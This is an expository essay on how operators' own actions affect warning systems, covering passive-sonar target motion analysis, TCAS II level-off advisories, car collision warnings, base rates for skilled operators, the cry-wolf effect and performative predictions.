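Navies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A ship using passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, can measure another vessel's direction but not its distance. If both vessels hold a constant course and speed, the ship cannot work out the distance, however many times it measures the direction.

The reason is that bearings depend only on the shape of the relative motion, not on its scale. A target at twice the distance, moving twice as fast relative to the listening ship, would be in the same direction at every moment. In this example the listening ship goes north at 10 knots for an hour, then turns east at the same speed for half an hour:

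| | Nearer target | Farther target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 miles east | 10 miles east |
| Course and speed | north at 14 knots | north at 18 knots |
| Position relative to the ship after one hour | 5 miles east, 4 north | 10 miles east, 8 north |
| Bearing after one hour | 51° | 51° |
| Position relative to the ship after the eastward leg | directly north, 11 miles | 5 miles east, 17 north |
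| Bearing after the eastward leg | 0° | 16° |

For the first hour the two targets have identical bearings, so even better sonar could not tell them apart. Within half an hour of the turn, their bearings differ enough to distinguish them.

Nardone and Aidala (1980), in *Necessary and Sufficient Observability Conditions for Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis*, worked out which manoeuvres are sufficient. The ship has to change its velocity, but not every change is enough. A manoeuvre adds no information if, at every moment, the ship is on the same line to the target as it would have been on its old course. The bearings are then the same as if the ship had never manoeuvred. Because these bearings can still change over time, people had assumed that such a manoeuvre was adequate.

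Nardone and Aidala thought this would seldom cause trouble in practice, since ships usually sail straight legs with turns between them. They expected more difficulty at long range, where the bearing hardly changes, and when measurements are few or intermittent. *Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis* extends the analysis to observers that turn or accelerate gently, and identifies the "ghost" targets that would produce the same bearings as the real target when the observer's manoeuvre is inadequate.

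The timing of a turn also matters. Ciuonzo, Willett and Bar-Shalom (2013), in *Tracking the Tracker from its Passive Sonar ML-PDA Estimates*, note that a turn at the very beginning or end of the observation period is almost as uninformative as no turn, because the path is then nearly a single straight leg. A turn near the middle is much more informative. Similarly, the counting aid's error is 29% when the user turns on the last of six moves and 4.9% when she turns halfway.

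An observer may still need to manoeuvre even with an extra measurement. *A Bearing-Angle Approach for Unknown Target Motion Analysis Based on Visual Measurements* (2024) adds the angle that a target fills in a camera's view. If the target's size is unknown and both observer and target keep a constant velocity, the target's distance still can't be determined, because a large target far away can look the same as a small one nearby.

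Targets that also manoeuvre are even harder to track. *Observability-Enhanced Target Motion Estimation via Bearing-Box* (2026) reviews results showing that the observer's motion has to be one order more complex than the target's. The observer has to accelerate if the target's velocity is constant, and she has to vary her acceleration if the target's acceleration is constant.

The comparison with the ship aid is imperfect. A sonar target that holds its course does not react to the listening ship, so the manoeuvre works by changing the geometry, while a hunting or shadowing ship can be identified by its reactions. In both cases, however, the operator can collect a lot of data that does not help answer her question.

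### A procedure for a real aid

Few real aids are simple enough to work out by hand, but an evaluator can simulate them:

1. Write down how each kind of threat and each kind of harmless object responds to the user, including how often it departs from its plan.
2. List the strategies to test. These should include ordinary ones, preferably taken from recordings of real users, at least one that reacts to the suspects, and some that are deliberately bad, such as keeping pace with a harmless ship.
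3. Run every strategy through the same set of scenarios, letting the threat respond afresh to each.
4. Calculate the aid's accuracy for each strategy after each number of moves. If some scenarios contain no threat, calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate separately.
5. Report the worst strategy as well as the average, and say how much weight each strategy has in the average.

The last step matters because the aid's average accuracy depends on how many users follow each strategy. If a third of users always ran alongside the patrol ship, a third did so for half of their moves and the rest never did, the aid in the illustration would be right about 82% of the time after six moves. For the first group, however, it would be no better than a coin toss.

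An evaluator needs about 1,800 runs for each strategy to estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Rare errors require many more runs. If the error rate is 0.07%, she would need more than 14,000 runs to see ten errors.

Evaluators can easily overlook how the user moves. *Early Classification of Intent for Maritime Domains Using Multinomial Hidden Markov Models* (Carlson, Navalta and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained to recognise ships that try to ram, herd or block another vessel. Its inputs depend on how both ships steer, because they include whether the distance between the two is shrinking and how their headings change relative to each other. The researchers started the suspect ship from all four sides of the defending ship, but the defending ship always used the same controller, which steered towards a goal while following the international collision rules.

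Carlson and colleagues recognised that the ship's evasive manoeuvres affected both the training and the testing. Their accuracy figures therefore describe how the system performs when the ship is steered that way. A captain who holds her course for longer, or turns away earlier, might get noticeably different results. Running the same scenarios with two or three other controllers would show how much the accuracy changes.

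### Opponents who adapt, and users nobody simulated

The calculation assumes that a threat keeps following its rule while the user tests it. A pursuer that realises what she is doing can stop responding for a while. In the illustration, if the shadowing ship ignores half of her turns and keeps going right on those moves, the aid's error after six moves that all avoid the patrol ship's direction rises from 0.07% to 5.7%. If the shadowing ship ignored every turn, it would look exactly like the patrol ship and the error would return to 50%, but it would also lose its position relative to her.

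Hiding a strategy may require only a small loss of performance. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, studied a radar that adjusts its signals and beams to the target it is tracking. The target can vary its own behaviour, observe how the radar responds, work out the radar's objective, and then jam it more effectively. The researchers designed a radar that deliberately responds a little less well than it could, so that the target's statistical test is likely to fail. In their numerical examples, a small loss of performance hid the radar's strategy to a large extent.

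Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the target doesn't suspect any of this. A target that did could change its test, and the radar could then change its disguise, but they leave that contest to future work. Any accuracy figure is provisional when the opponent has studied the aid, but an evaluator can at least add a few evasive threats to the simulation, such as one that responds late or only some of the time, and check which strategies still expose them.

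The simulated users can be just as unrealistic. Nobody in a real crew steers in a perfect circle regardless of what is nearby. People also stop when they feel sure, whereas a simulated user typically makes a set number of moves. This difference can bias the results in either direction, because a person who stops as soon as the highlight settles may stop early on a lucky guess, but one who continues only when the picture is confusing makes the extra moves where they are most useful.

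Replaying recorded moves from real users is the best protection against such errors, as long as the simulated threat responds to those moves as a real one would. No simulation can show whether people choose informative moves without being taught to.

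## Alarms set off by the operator's own path in aircraft and cars

The ship aid relies on its user's maneuvers for evidence. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners, can instead locate other aircraft no matter how its own crew flies. But it also projects the crew's climb or descent forward, so a crew can set off a collision alarm while following the controller's instructions exactly. Car warnings about following distance and lane position have a similar weakness.

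### How a correct climb sets off an advisory

TCAS II calculates how soon two aircraft would meet if both continued on their current paths. It issues a resolution advisory if that time is below a threshold, which varies with altitude. *Softening Level-Offs* (Rosenkrans, 2011) quotes an Airbus test pilot who puts the threshold at 30 seconds between 10,000 and 20,000 ft.

*RAs and 1000 ft level-off manoeuvres* (2003), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, illustrates the problem with an example. One aircraft flies level at 11,000 ft while another, on a crossing course, climbs at 3,400 ft/min and is cleared to 10,000 ft. TCAS II issues an advisory when the climbing aircraft is 30 seconds from the other's altitude. At this rate, that is 1,700 ft below the other aircraft and 700 ft below its own cleared altitude. At 1,500 ft/min, 30 seconds of climb would cover only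 750 ft, so the aircraft would level off 1,000 ft below the other without getting close enough to trigger the advisory.

The same sum works for other rates, assuming that the aircraft has not yet begun to slow down:

| Rate of climb or descent | Distance covered in 30 seconds | Where the advisory comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft/min | 750 ft | Nowhere |
| 2,000 ft/min | 1,000 ft | At the cleared altitude |
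| 3,400 ft/min | 1,700 ft | 700 ft before the cleared altitude |
| 4,000 ft/min | 2,000 ft | 1,000 ft before the cleared altitude |

EUROCONTROL's later bulletin *Not so fast…* (2012) describes a real incident that matches the last row. An Airbus A300 was descending to 18,000 ft at 4,000 ft/min while a Fokker F27 flew level at 17,000 ft. The A300 crew got their advisory as they passed 19,000 ft.

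When one aircraft climbs toward another that is descending, their vertical rates add. Botargues's *TCAP* describes an A320 climbing to 13,000 ft at 2,800 ft/min and an A340 descending to 14,000 ft at 2,200 ft/min. Both get advisories when they are 2,400 ft apart, which is 29 seconds from the same altitude at their combined rate of 5,000 ft/min. By this arithmetic, even two crews who each kept to 1,500 ft/min could get an advisory if they reached their altitudes at the same time, because together they would cover 1,500 ft in 30 seconds.

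The real logic issues advisories less readily than the calculation above suggests, because it also requires the aircraft to be converging horizontally. Since version 7, it has used shorter thresholds for level aircraft and detected the start of a level-off sooner. EUROCONTROL found that version 7 reduced advisories of this kind but did not eliminate them.

Part of the trouble is that the 1,000 ft spacing rule predates the jets that now use it. Authorities chose it about 50 years before the 2003 bulletin, when most airliners had piston engines and climbed or descended at about 500 ft/min. An aircraft takes two minutes to cover 1,000 ft at that rate, but only 12 seconds at 5,000 ft/min.

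TCAS II does not use the altitude that the pilot has selected on the autopilot, although doing so would be the obvious fix. EUROCONTROL explains that the system has to remain an independent safety net. According to the 2003 bulletin, an autopilot fault or failure was behind about 20% of the "level busts" (failures to stop at the cleared altitude) reported at two major European airlines. If TCAS II relied on the selected altitude, it might not give an alert when a faulty autopilot failed to level off there.

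A crew's rate of climb can also set off an alarm in another aircraft's cockpit. In another incident from the 2003 bulletin, an Embraer 145 climbed at about 7,000 ft/min towards 17,000 ft, beneath a Saab 340 flying level at 18,000 ft. The Embraer's crew got an advisory to slow their climb. Six seconds later the Saab's crew, who had not changed their path, got an advisory to climb. To explain the Saab's alarm, an evaluator would need to look at the Embraer's climb as well as the Saab's own flying.

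### How common these advisories are

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from 12 months of radar recordings of the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Of these, 65% were instructions to level off. Such advisories typically come when an aircraft approaches its cleared altitude fast and another aircraft is at the next level. The 65% includes every level-off instruction, whether or not the encounter fit this description, so the share of true 1,000 ft level-offs may be somewhat different.

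American figures look quite unlike this. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 advisories from the areas around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and the cities of Southern California. Only about 7% came from level-offs 1,000 ft apart, but the share varied greatly with the class of airspace:

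| US airspace | Level-offs 1,000 ft apart | Aircraft 500 ft apart | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (above 18,000 ft) | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Class B (around the busiest airports) | 10% | 67% | 22% |
| Class C (around medium-sized airports) | 2% | 69% | 29% |
| Class D (around smaller airports with a tower) | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Class E (other controlled airspace) | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| All | 7% | 66% | 27% |

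Small aircraft are the main reason for the difference. In the United States, an airliner flying under instrument rules may pass 500 ft above or below an aircraft whose pilot is navigating by sight. TCAS II can issue an advisory whenever the vertical spacing is less than 600 ft, so this legal spacing sets it off even if both aircraft are level. In Class A airspace everyone flies under instrument rules and stays 1,000 ft apart, so the 500 ft advisories disappear and level-offs cause most advisories.

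The European recordings contain many more advisories from high altitudes. Of these European advisories, 56% came above 20,000 ft (Drozdowski, 2021, *Traffic Alert And Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*), so the European 65% is unsurprisingly close to the American figure for Class A.

In about half of the American advisories, both aircraft were flying level 500 ft apart, so slowing a climb would not have prevented them. These advisories depend on where a crew flies. Business jets, which use smaller airports more, received 38% of them, and the major airlines received 26%. The major airlines received 52% of the advisories for 1,000 ft level-offs, and business jets received 26%. Because operators receive different mixtures of alarms from the same device, a remedy that works for one may do little for another.

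### Asking pilots to slow down

In November 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, recommended that crews keep their vertical speed below 1,500 ft/min for the last 1,000 ft before their cleared altitude when they know of another aircraft at or approaching the next level, unless a controller tells them otherwise. By 2012, according to EUROCONTROL, monitoring showed "no significant change" in how often these advisories occurred. The bulletin gives no counts, but this wording rules out a large improvement, though not a small one.

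The advice seems sound. When EUROCONTROL simulated the A300 incident again with the crew reducing their vertical speed to 1,500 ft/min by the time they had 1,000 ft to go, there was no advisory. But Botargues, an Airbus engineer, writes that pilots rarely follow such recommendations and that some find them difficult because they require a lot of anticipation.

Her example of the A320 and the A340 suggests why. Before a resolution advisory, TCAS II normally gives a traffic advisory, which only draws attention to another aircraft. The A320 crew, climbing at 2,800 ft/min, get their traffic advisory at 11,600 ft and their resolution advisory 15 seconds later, at 12,300 ft. If they did not already know about the other aircraft, they have to notice the traffic advisory, remember the recommendation, select a lower climb rate and wait for the aircraft to respond in that time.

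The wording of the recommendation may also be part of the problem. The A300 incident shows that a crew descending at 4,000 ft/min who start to slow down 1,000 ft from their cleared altitude are too late. Airbus tells its pilots to keep to 1,500 ft/min for the last 2,000 ft, which gives them more room.

Drozdowski's tables allow a rough check on how much the recommendation could achieve. Among the aircraft that received an advisory to level off and had a recorded vertical rate, 72% were climbing or descending faster than 1,500 ft/min eight seconds before the advisory. The other 28% were already at or below that rate, and some of them were probably meeting another aircraft that was climbing or descending fast. So if one crew always followed the recommendation, that might prevent most advisories, but not all. The tables do not give the distance to the cleared altitude, so they cannot show how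 many of the fast crews were ignoring the recommendation.

Controllers can remove some of the risk by changing the routes. These advisories cluster at particular points where arriving and departing aircraft cross, as Olszta and Olson found near Los Angeles and Dallas. Controllers began to keep aircraft arriving at Geneva 2,000 ft from those leaving Lyon, and near Paris they delayed one descent by four nautical miles. Neither change significantly affected capacity, according to the 2003 bulletin, but each solves the problem in only one place.

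Fourteen years after the ICAO recommendation, EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) was still repeating it to pilots.

### Slowing the aircraft automatically

The alternative is for the autopilot to slow the aircraft. Airbus developed a function for this, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, tested the idea in simulation. It works as follows:

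1. TCAS II gives a traffic advisory.
2. The flight computer checks that the autopilot or flight director (which shows the pilot what to fly) is on, and that the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude and is close enough to it.
3. If so, it reduces the rate of climb or descent, and keeps it at or below 1,500 ft/min for the last 2,000 ft.
4. The slower approach continues until the aircraft has levelled off, even if the traffic advisory ends sooner.

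The function reacts to the same traffic advisory that gives a human crew so little time. It doesn't change climbs and descents without an advisory, which matters to airlines because a slow approach adds time. According to Botargues, levelling off takes an average of 40 seconds longer when the function acts.

SESAR's engineers found in simulations that the function reduced level-off advisories by a factor of 30, or by a factor of 70 when they gave it stronger protection against repeated traffic advisories.

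Their estimate that unnecessary advisories in Europe would fall from one per 1,600 flight hours to roughly one per 50,000 is less reliable. They assumed one advisory of any kind per 800 flight hours, half of them unnecessary. Drozdowski later counted one per 7,259 flight hours in the European radar data, and airlines' records for short and medium flights gave one per 3,400 to 6,691. If half of the advisories in the radar data were unnecessary, the rate of unnecessary advisories without the function would be about one per 14,500 flight hours. The function could still prevent the same proportion of them, but it would spare crews far fewer alarms.

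Airbus reported that, in its own simulations of several hundred level-offs, the function prevented every unnecessary advisory for both crews, even when only one of the two aircraft had it. This is probably because slowing one aircraft gives the other time to level off first, leaving only one still closing the gap. Airlines would therefore benefit from equipment on other airlines' aircraft as well as their own. In the SESAR study, if a quarter of suitable aircraft had the function, those aircraft would receive 47% fewer advisories of all kinds.

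The new function hardly changed the risk of collision, which SESAR's engineers measured as the risk with TCAS II divided by the risk without it. This ratio was 34.2% without the function and 33.9% or 34.0% when every suitable aircraft had it, a difference close to the margin of error.

But the simulations also showed two side effects. In a "jump", a controller lets one aircraft climb or descend past another. The function may then slow the aircraft just as it passes, bringing the two closer vertically and causing an extra advisory. Of the advisories added in jumps, 94% were in encounters where the aircraft were already closer than the rules allow. The function can avoid the added advisories by taking the other aircraft's altitude into account, but TCAS II would first have to supply the altitude in a different format. Crews also sometimes get a second traffic advisory about the same aircraft,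 a side effect the engineers considered minor.

Both remedies aim at the same flying, but they differ in what they ask of the crew and in the evidence behind them:

| | ICAO recommendation | Automatic function |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows the aircraft | The crew | The autopilot, or the crew following the flight director |
| When | When the crew know of traffic at the next level | After a traffic advisory near the selected altitude |
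| Evidence | Monitoring of real flights | Simulation |
| Result | No significant change by 2012 | Advisories in level-offs 30 to 70 times less likely |
| Known drawback | Pilots rarely apply it | Extra advisories in jumps, repeated traffic advisories |

Airbus calls its function TCAS Alert Prevention. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, it is on all A350s, on A380s delivered since July 2013, on all A330s built since October 2017 and on all aircraft of the A320 family built since early 2021. Airlines can add it to many older aircraft.

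None of these sources reports how many advisories the function has prevented in service. The assumed rate of one advisory per 800 flight hours and the measured rate of one per 7,259 come from different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that the function works. Drozdowski's data also date from before the pandemic, when Airbus had not yet made the function standard on the A320 family, its main short-haul aircraft. Airbus has published results from more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, but they concern a different function, which flies the manoeuvre after an advisory. A fair test would compare otherwise similar aircraft with and without Alert Prevention on the same routes, and would also count advisories on the aircraft they meet.

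### Are these advisories really false?

Many aviation specialists would object to calling these advisories errors. The 2003 bulletin says they are "not false alerts", and Olszta and Olson conclude that TCAS II generally works as its designers intended. But the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced airborne collision avoidance system ACAS operations using autoflight* calls them false alerts.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a threat. Nearly all of these advisories are true if a threat means two aircraft that would come dangerously close on their present paths, but most are false if it means a crew that is actually going to miss its cleared altitude. An evaluator has to choose one definition before calculating a predictive value, and the second definition is closer to what a pilot wants to know.

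The defenders have a good argument, though, because crews do miss their altitudes. One major European state had received more than 500 reports of level busts a year since 1998, according to the 2003 bulletin. In one case, a Boeing 737 without TCAS flew through its cleared altitude and passed within 100 ft vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally of another airliner. In another, an A320 crew misheard their clearance and descended towards a Boeing 767, but both aircraft had TCAS II, the crews followed its advisories, and the aircraft stayed at least 700 ft apart vertically. Crews can't be sure in the moment which kind of advisory they have, so EUROCONTROL tells them to follow every one.

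A crew who slow down still have this protection. At 3,400 ft/min, the advisory comes 700 ft before the cleared altitude, when a crew who are about to level off and a crew who have forgotten to are flying the same path. At 1,500 ft/min, only a crew who forget to level off get an advisory. It comes 250 ft beyond their cleared altitude, when they are 750 ft from the other aircraft, and gives them the same 30 seconds of warning.

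Olszta and Olson also argue that the unnecessary advisories do little harm. In 85% of the American encounters at 1,000 ft, the instruction was only to limit or watch the vertical rate, which suits a crew about to level off anyway. When both aircraft had TCAS II, the level aircraft almost never received an advisory.

European experience is less reassuring, because pilots often respond wrongly. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, 12 seconds after an advisory to level off, crews had followed it correctly in 63% of cases and were doing the opposite in 19%. The researchers did not investigate why. In one incident in the 2012 bulletin, a Boeing 747 was climbing at over 2,000 ft/min towards 26,000 ft while a Fokker 100 descended to 27,000 ft. TCAS II issued an advisory to slow the climb, but the 747's crew climbed faster. The two aircraft passed 350 ft apart, and the 747 ended up 1,500 ft above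 its cleared altitude. A slower climb beforehand might have prevented the advisory and therefore the mistake. Frequent unnecessary alarms can also make crews trust the necessary ones less.

### Following distance and lane changes in cars

A forward collision warning in a car has much the same problem as TCAS II. A simple version divides the distance to the car ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing, and warns the driver if the resulting time is too short. It cannot directly detect what the driver plans to do.

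Suppose that a device warns at four seconds and that two drivers are each following another car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). One keeps a gap of one second, or 30 metres, and the other a gap of two seconds, or 60 metres. The cars ahead brake gently, losing two metres per second every second, and both drivers respond after three seconds:

| | One-second gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left after three seconds | 21 m | 51 m |
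| Speed at which the gap is closing | 6 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Time to collision | 3.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Warning | Yes | No |

The traffic and the drivers' reactions are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the following distance. As with aircraft alarms, people could disagree about whether the first warning is false. The driver may have been watching the brake lights, but she had much less room for a mistake.

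Overtaking is even more like the level-off. A driver closing on a slow lorry at 10 metres per second gets a warning if she pulls out 30 metres behind it, three seconds from a collision, but not if she pulls out 50 metres behind it, five seconds away. In both cases she meant all along to change lanes, just as the pilot meant to level off.

Drivers can usually indicate to a lane departure warning system that they intend to change lanes by using the turn signal, and many of these systems stay silent while it is on. If a driver changes lanes without signalling, the system can't distinguish her from one who is drifting off the road.

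In an invented example, two drivers each change lanes 100 times in a month and drift out of their lane by accident five times. Both cars have the same warning device, which catches every drift (a hit rate of 100%) but also warns at every unsignalled lane change. The first driver signals 95% of the time, so she gets five true warnings and five false ones, and the predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, is 50%. The second driver signals half the time, so he gets five true warnings and 50 false ones, and the predictive value is 9%.

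Drivers might also change their habits once they have such a device. If the second driver got tired of the warnings and began to signal 95% of the time, the predictive value would rise from 9% to 50% with no change to the device. But if he came to rely on the forward collision warning and followed other cars more closely, that warning would go off more often. To measure such changes, an evaluator would need to record how people drive with the warnings off and then on, and would also need a second group who never get the warnings, because drivers may change their habits as they get used to a car.

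## Why better operators get less trustworthy warnings

The driver who rarely signals gets mostly false warnings because of a bad habit, but someone who runs a chemical plant may get them because she is good at her job. Joachim Meyer and Yuval Bitan made this argument in 2002 about warning systems for processes that people control.

### The argument and the arithmetic

1. Warnings are imperfect. The device misses some faults, and sometimes it warns when there is no fault.
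2. Skilled operators prevent faults, for instance by correcting a slow rise in temperature before it becomes a problem.
3. A skilled operator's plant therefore has a lower base rate of faults.
4. If the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, a lower base rate means that a smaller share of the warnings is true.

Suppose that a device with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks a plant once an hour for 1,000 hours. A novice has a fault in 20% of these hours and an expert in 2%:

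| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 200 | 20 |
| True warnings | 180 | 18 |
| False warnings | 80 | 98 |
| Silent hours with a fault | 20 | 2 |
| Silent hours without a fault | 720 | 882 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 69% | 16% |
| Share of silent hours without a fault | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The expert gets fewer than half as many warnings as the novice (116 against 260), but she gets more false ones, because she has more fault-free hours in which the device can raise a false alarm. Silence is also more trustworthy for her, since only two of her 884 silent hours contain a fault, compared with 20 of the novice's 740.

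The calculation is quicker with odds. A warning from this device multiplies the odds of a fault by nine, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. The novice's odds go from 1 in 4 to 9 in 4, and the expert's from 1 in 49 to 9 in 49. For 69% of the expert's warnings to be true, the device would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% instead of 10%. A plant that trains its operators well may therefore need a much better device to keep its warnings as believable as before.

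The device distinguishes faults from normal running equally well for both operators, so a test on the same set of faults would give them the same hit rate and false alarm rate. In the ship task, by contrast, careless steering makes the aid less accurate. The officer can fix this by steering differently, but it would make no sense for the expert to allow more faults just so that a larger share of her warnings are correct.

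Meyer and Bitan argued from an example of this kind and then demonstrated the effect in a process control experiment. They concluded that a warning's diagnostic value generally falls as operators get better.

"Generally" is a sensible qualification, because the hit rate and false alarm rate may not stay the same in a real plant. Many alarms go off when a reading crosses a limit, so an operator who keeps the temperature steady and far from the limit will probably get fewer false alarms as well as fewer faults. If the expert's false alarm rate fell to 1%, she would get 18 true warnings and about 10 false ones, so 65% would be true, almost the same percentage as for the novice. She may also prevent the gradual faults that the device catches easily, leaving mostly sudden ones that it tends to miss, which would lower the hit rate. An evaluator should therefore measure both rates for operators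 of different skill.

Less trustworthy warnings can still be worth acting on. If a missed fault is as bad as ten needless inspections, inspecting is worthwhile whenever more than one warning in ten is true, so the expert should inspect after every warning.

### When operators adjust to their warnings

Operators may not do that. If they answer fewer warnings once most of them turn out false, faults may become more common again, and the warnings more often true. The following rule is a toy, invented to show how such a loop behaves and not fitted to any data:

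- In each period, the operator's compliance equals the predictive value. If 69% of warnings are true, she answers 69% of them.
- The fault rate in the next period is 0.20 − 0.18 × compliance. It is 20% if she ignores every warning and 2% if she answers them all.

With the same device and a starting fault rate of 20%, the rule gives these results:

| Period | Fault rate | Share of warnings that are true |
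|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 69% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 56% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 53% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 51% |
| Eventually | 10.7% | 52% |

Each swing is about half as large as the one before. The starting fault rate doesn't affect the final one, so a plant that began at 2% would also settle at 10.7%. If the operator judged the device by several past periods instead of one, the swings would be smaller, but the fault rate would still settle at 10.7%.

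Changing the device, the operator or the effect of her response does change where the loop settles:

| Change to the toy rule | Fault rate | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 52% |
| The false alarm rate is 5% instead of 10% | 8.7% | 63% |
| Answering warnings prevents half as many faults | 14.6% | 61% |
| A skilled operator has a fault rate of 5% without warnings, and answering them all still prevents 90% of faults | 3.8% | 26% |
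| The operator answers every warning if more than half are true, otherwise none | Alternates between 20% and 2% | Alternates between 69% and 16% |
| The operator answers every warning regardless | 2% | 16% |

Halving the false alarm rate raises the share of true warnings from 52% to 63%. The share would reach 68% if faults stayed as common as before, but operators answer warnings more often when fewer are false, and so prevent more faults. In this version of the plant, the operator who answers every warning has the fewest faults and also the lowest share of true warnings.

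### Do people stop answering?

The loop depends on people responding to fewer warnings when few of them are true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a term for which Manzey and colleagues cite Breznitz (1984).

Laboratory studies mostly support it. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave people a tracking task and paid them for tracking accurately and responding quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slow ones predominated at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal given the bonuses and penalties. A slow response to a doubtful warning isn't necessarily a lapse, since the person may have something more useful to do.

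Manzey and colleagues also review an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most people matched probabilities, as in the toy rule, answering about the same share of alarms as were true. Only about 10% answered every alarm when 75% were true or none when 25% were true.

People respond to alarms much more often when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in all. The many unanswered alarms mentioned earlier came from the first, in which people could not check. In the second, people could look at the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and they ignored far fewer alarms. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but adding a further task did. A plant operator who can check a gauge may therefore keep responding to poor warnings until she has a busy shift.

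False warnings can also make people trust a device less when it gives no warning. In the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, a green cue meant "no threat" and was right 90% of the time in two of the conditions. Students relied on it when 95% of the red "threat" cues were right, but not when only 75% were. Each condition had only 15 students, so the result needs repeating. If it holds in a plant, the expert may be inclined to ignore the device's silence just when that silence is most reliable.

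The main evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers get a conflict alert when their computer projects that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts, 45% of them false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or answered them later. Instead, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The researchers concluded that the alert's rules needed no substantial change.

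This is good evidence about those centres, but it contradicts the laboratory results less than it seems to. Between 28% and 58% of alerts were false, so 42% to 72% were true, and most of Getty and colleagues' participants still responded quickly when a smaller share were true. Controllers can also check each alert on a radar screen, and Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alerts when they could check them. Finally, a comparison of a few centres (the group's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), mentions five) could easily miss a modest effect.

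Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, drew a more worrying conclusion from similar data. They examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of low altitude from 22 American facilities:

| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, centres handling cruising traffic | 62% | 91% |
| No response, facilities near airports | 44% | 61% |
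| Where controllers did respond, they acted before the alert | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share of unnecessary alerts | 81–87% | 87–97% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an official error, so controllers seem to have been right not to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues still wanted the Federal Aviation Administration to make reducing these alerts a top priority, because they interrupt work and may weaken controllers' response to a real one. Their estimate is much higher than 45% probably because they also counted alerts that were correct by the computer's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

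These controllers are the closest real-world counterpart to Meyer and Bitan's skilled operators. They prevent conflicts by acting early, and many of the alerts they still get concern conflicts they have already dealt with. The match is not exact, because an alert can also come after a controller has given an instruction but before the aircraft has turned, much as a correct climb can set off TCAS II. The controller's early action then adds a false alarm as well as removing a true one.

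A stronger test of the cry-wolf effect would need a place where almost all alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes such a place in West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false. The study surveyed controllers' workload and awareness of the traffic but did not measure whether they ignored alerts.

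### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some warnings look false because people heeded them. If a device warns that a tank will overflow and the operator prevents it by closing a valve, the log has a warning with no overflow after it, which an evaluator may count as a false alarm.

Researchers would call this warning performative. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who in 1962 applied it to utterances that aim to bring about an action (*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to predictions in 2020 (*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, 2022). Kim and Perdomo then used "outcome performativity" for the narrower case in which a decision changes the outcome for a particular individual (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). A medical warning that leads a doctor to treat a patient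 fits this narrower sense.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Under the toy rule, for example, if a manufacturer told operators that 69% of warnings were true, they would answer 69% of them, faults would become rarer, and the statement would become false. If it told them 52%, they would answer 52% and the statement would stay true, but the plant would have five times as many faults as it would if they answered every warning.

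A warning is therefore best read as a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts on it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* takes this view of intensive care and policing models, which are meant to prompt action that makes their predictions wrong.

### Models that seem to fail because they work

Suppose that a hospital model with the same hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 10% judges 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would deteriorate if nobody acted on its warnings. Clinicians treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 80% of the deteriorations among them. An evaluator who later compares the warnings with what happened gets these figures:

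| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Clinicians treat all flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 56 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 180 of 260 | 36 of 260 |
| Apparent predictive value | 69% | 14% |
| Apparent hit rate | 90% | 64% |
| Apparent false alarm rate | 10% | 24% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 97.3% | 97.3% |

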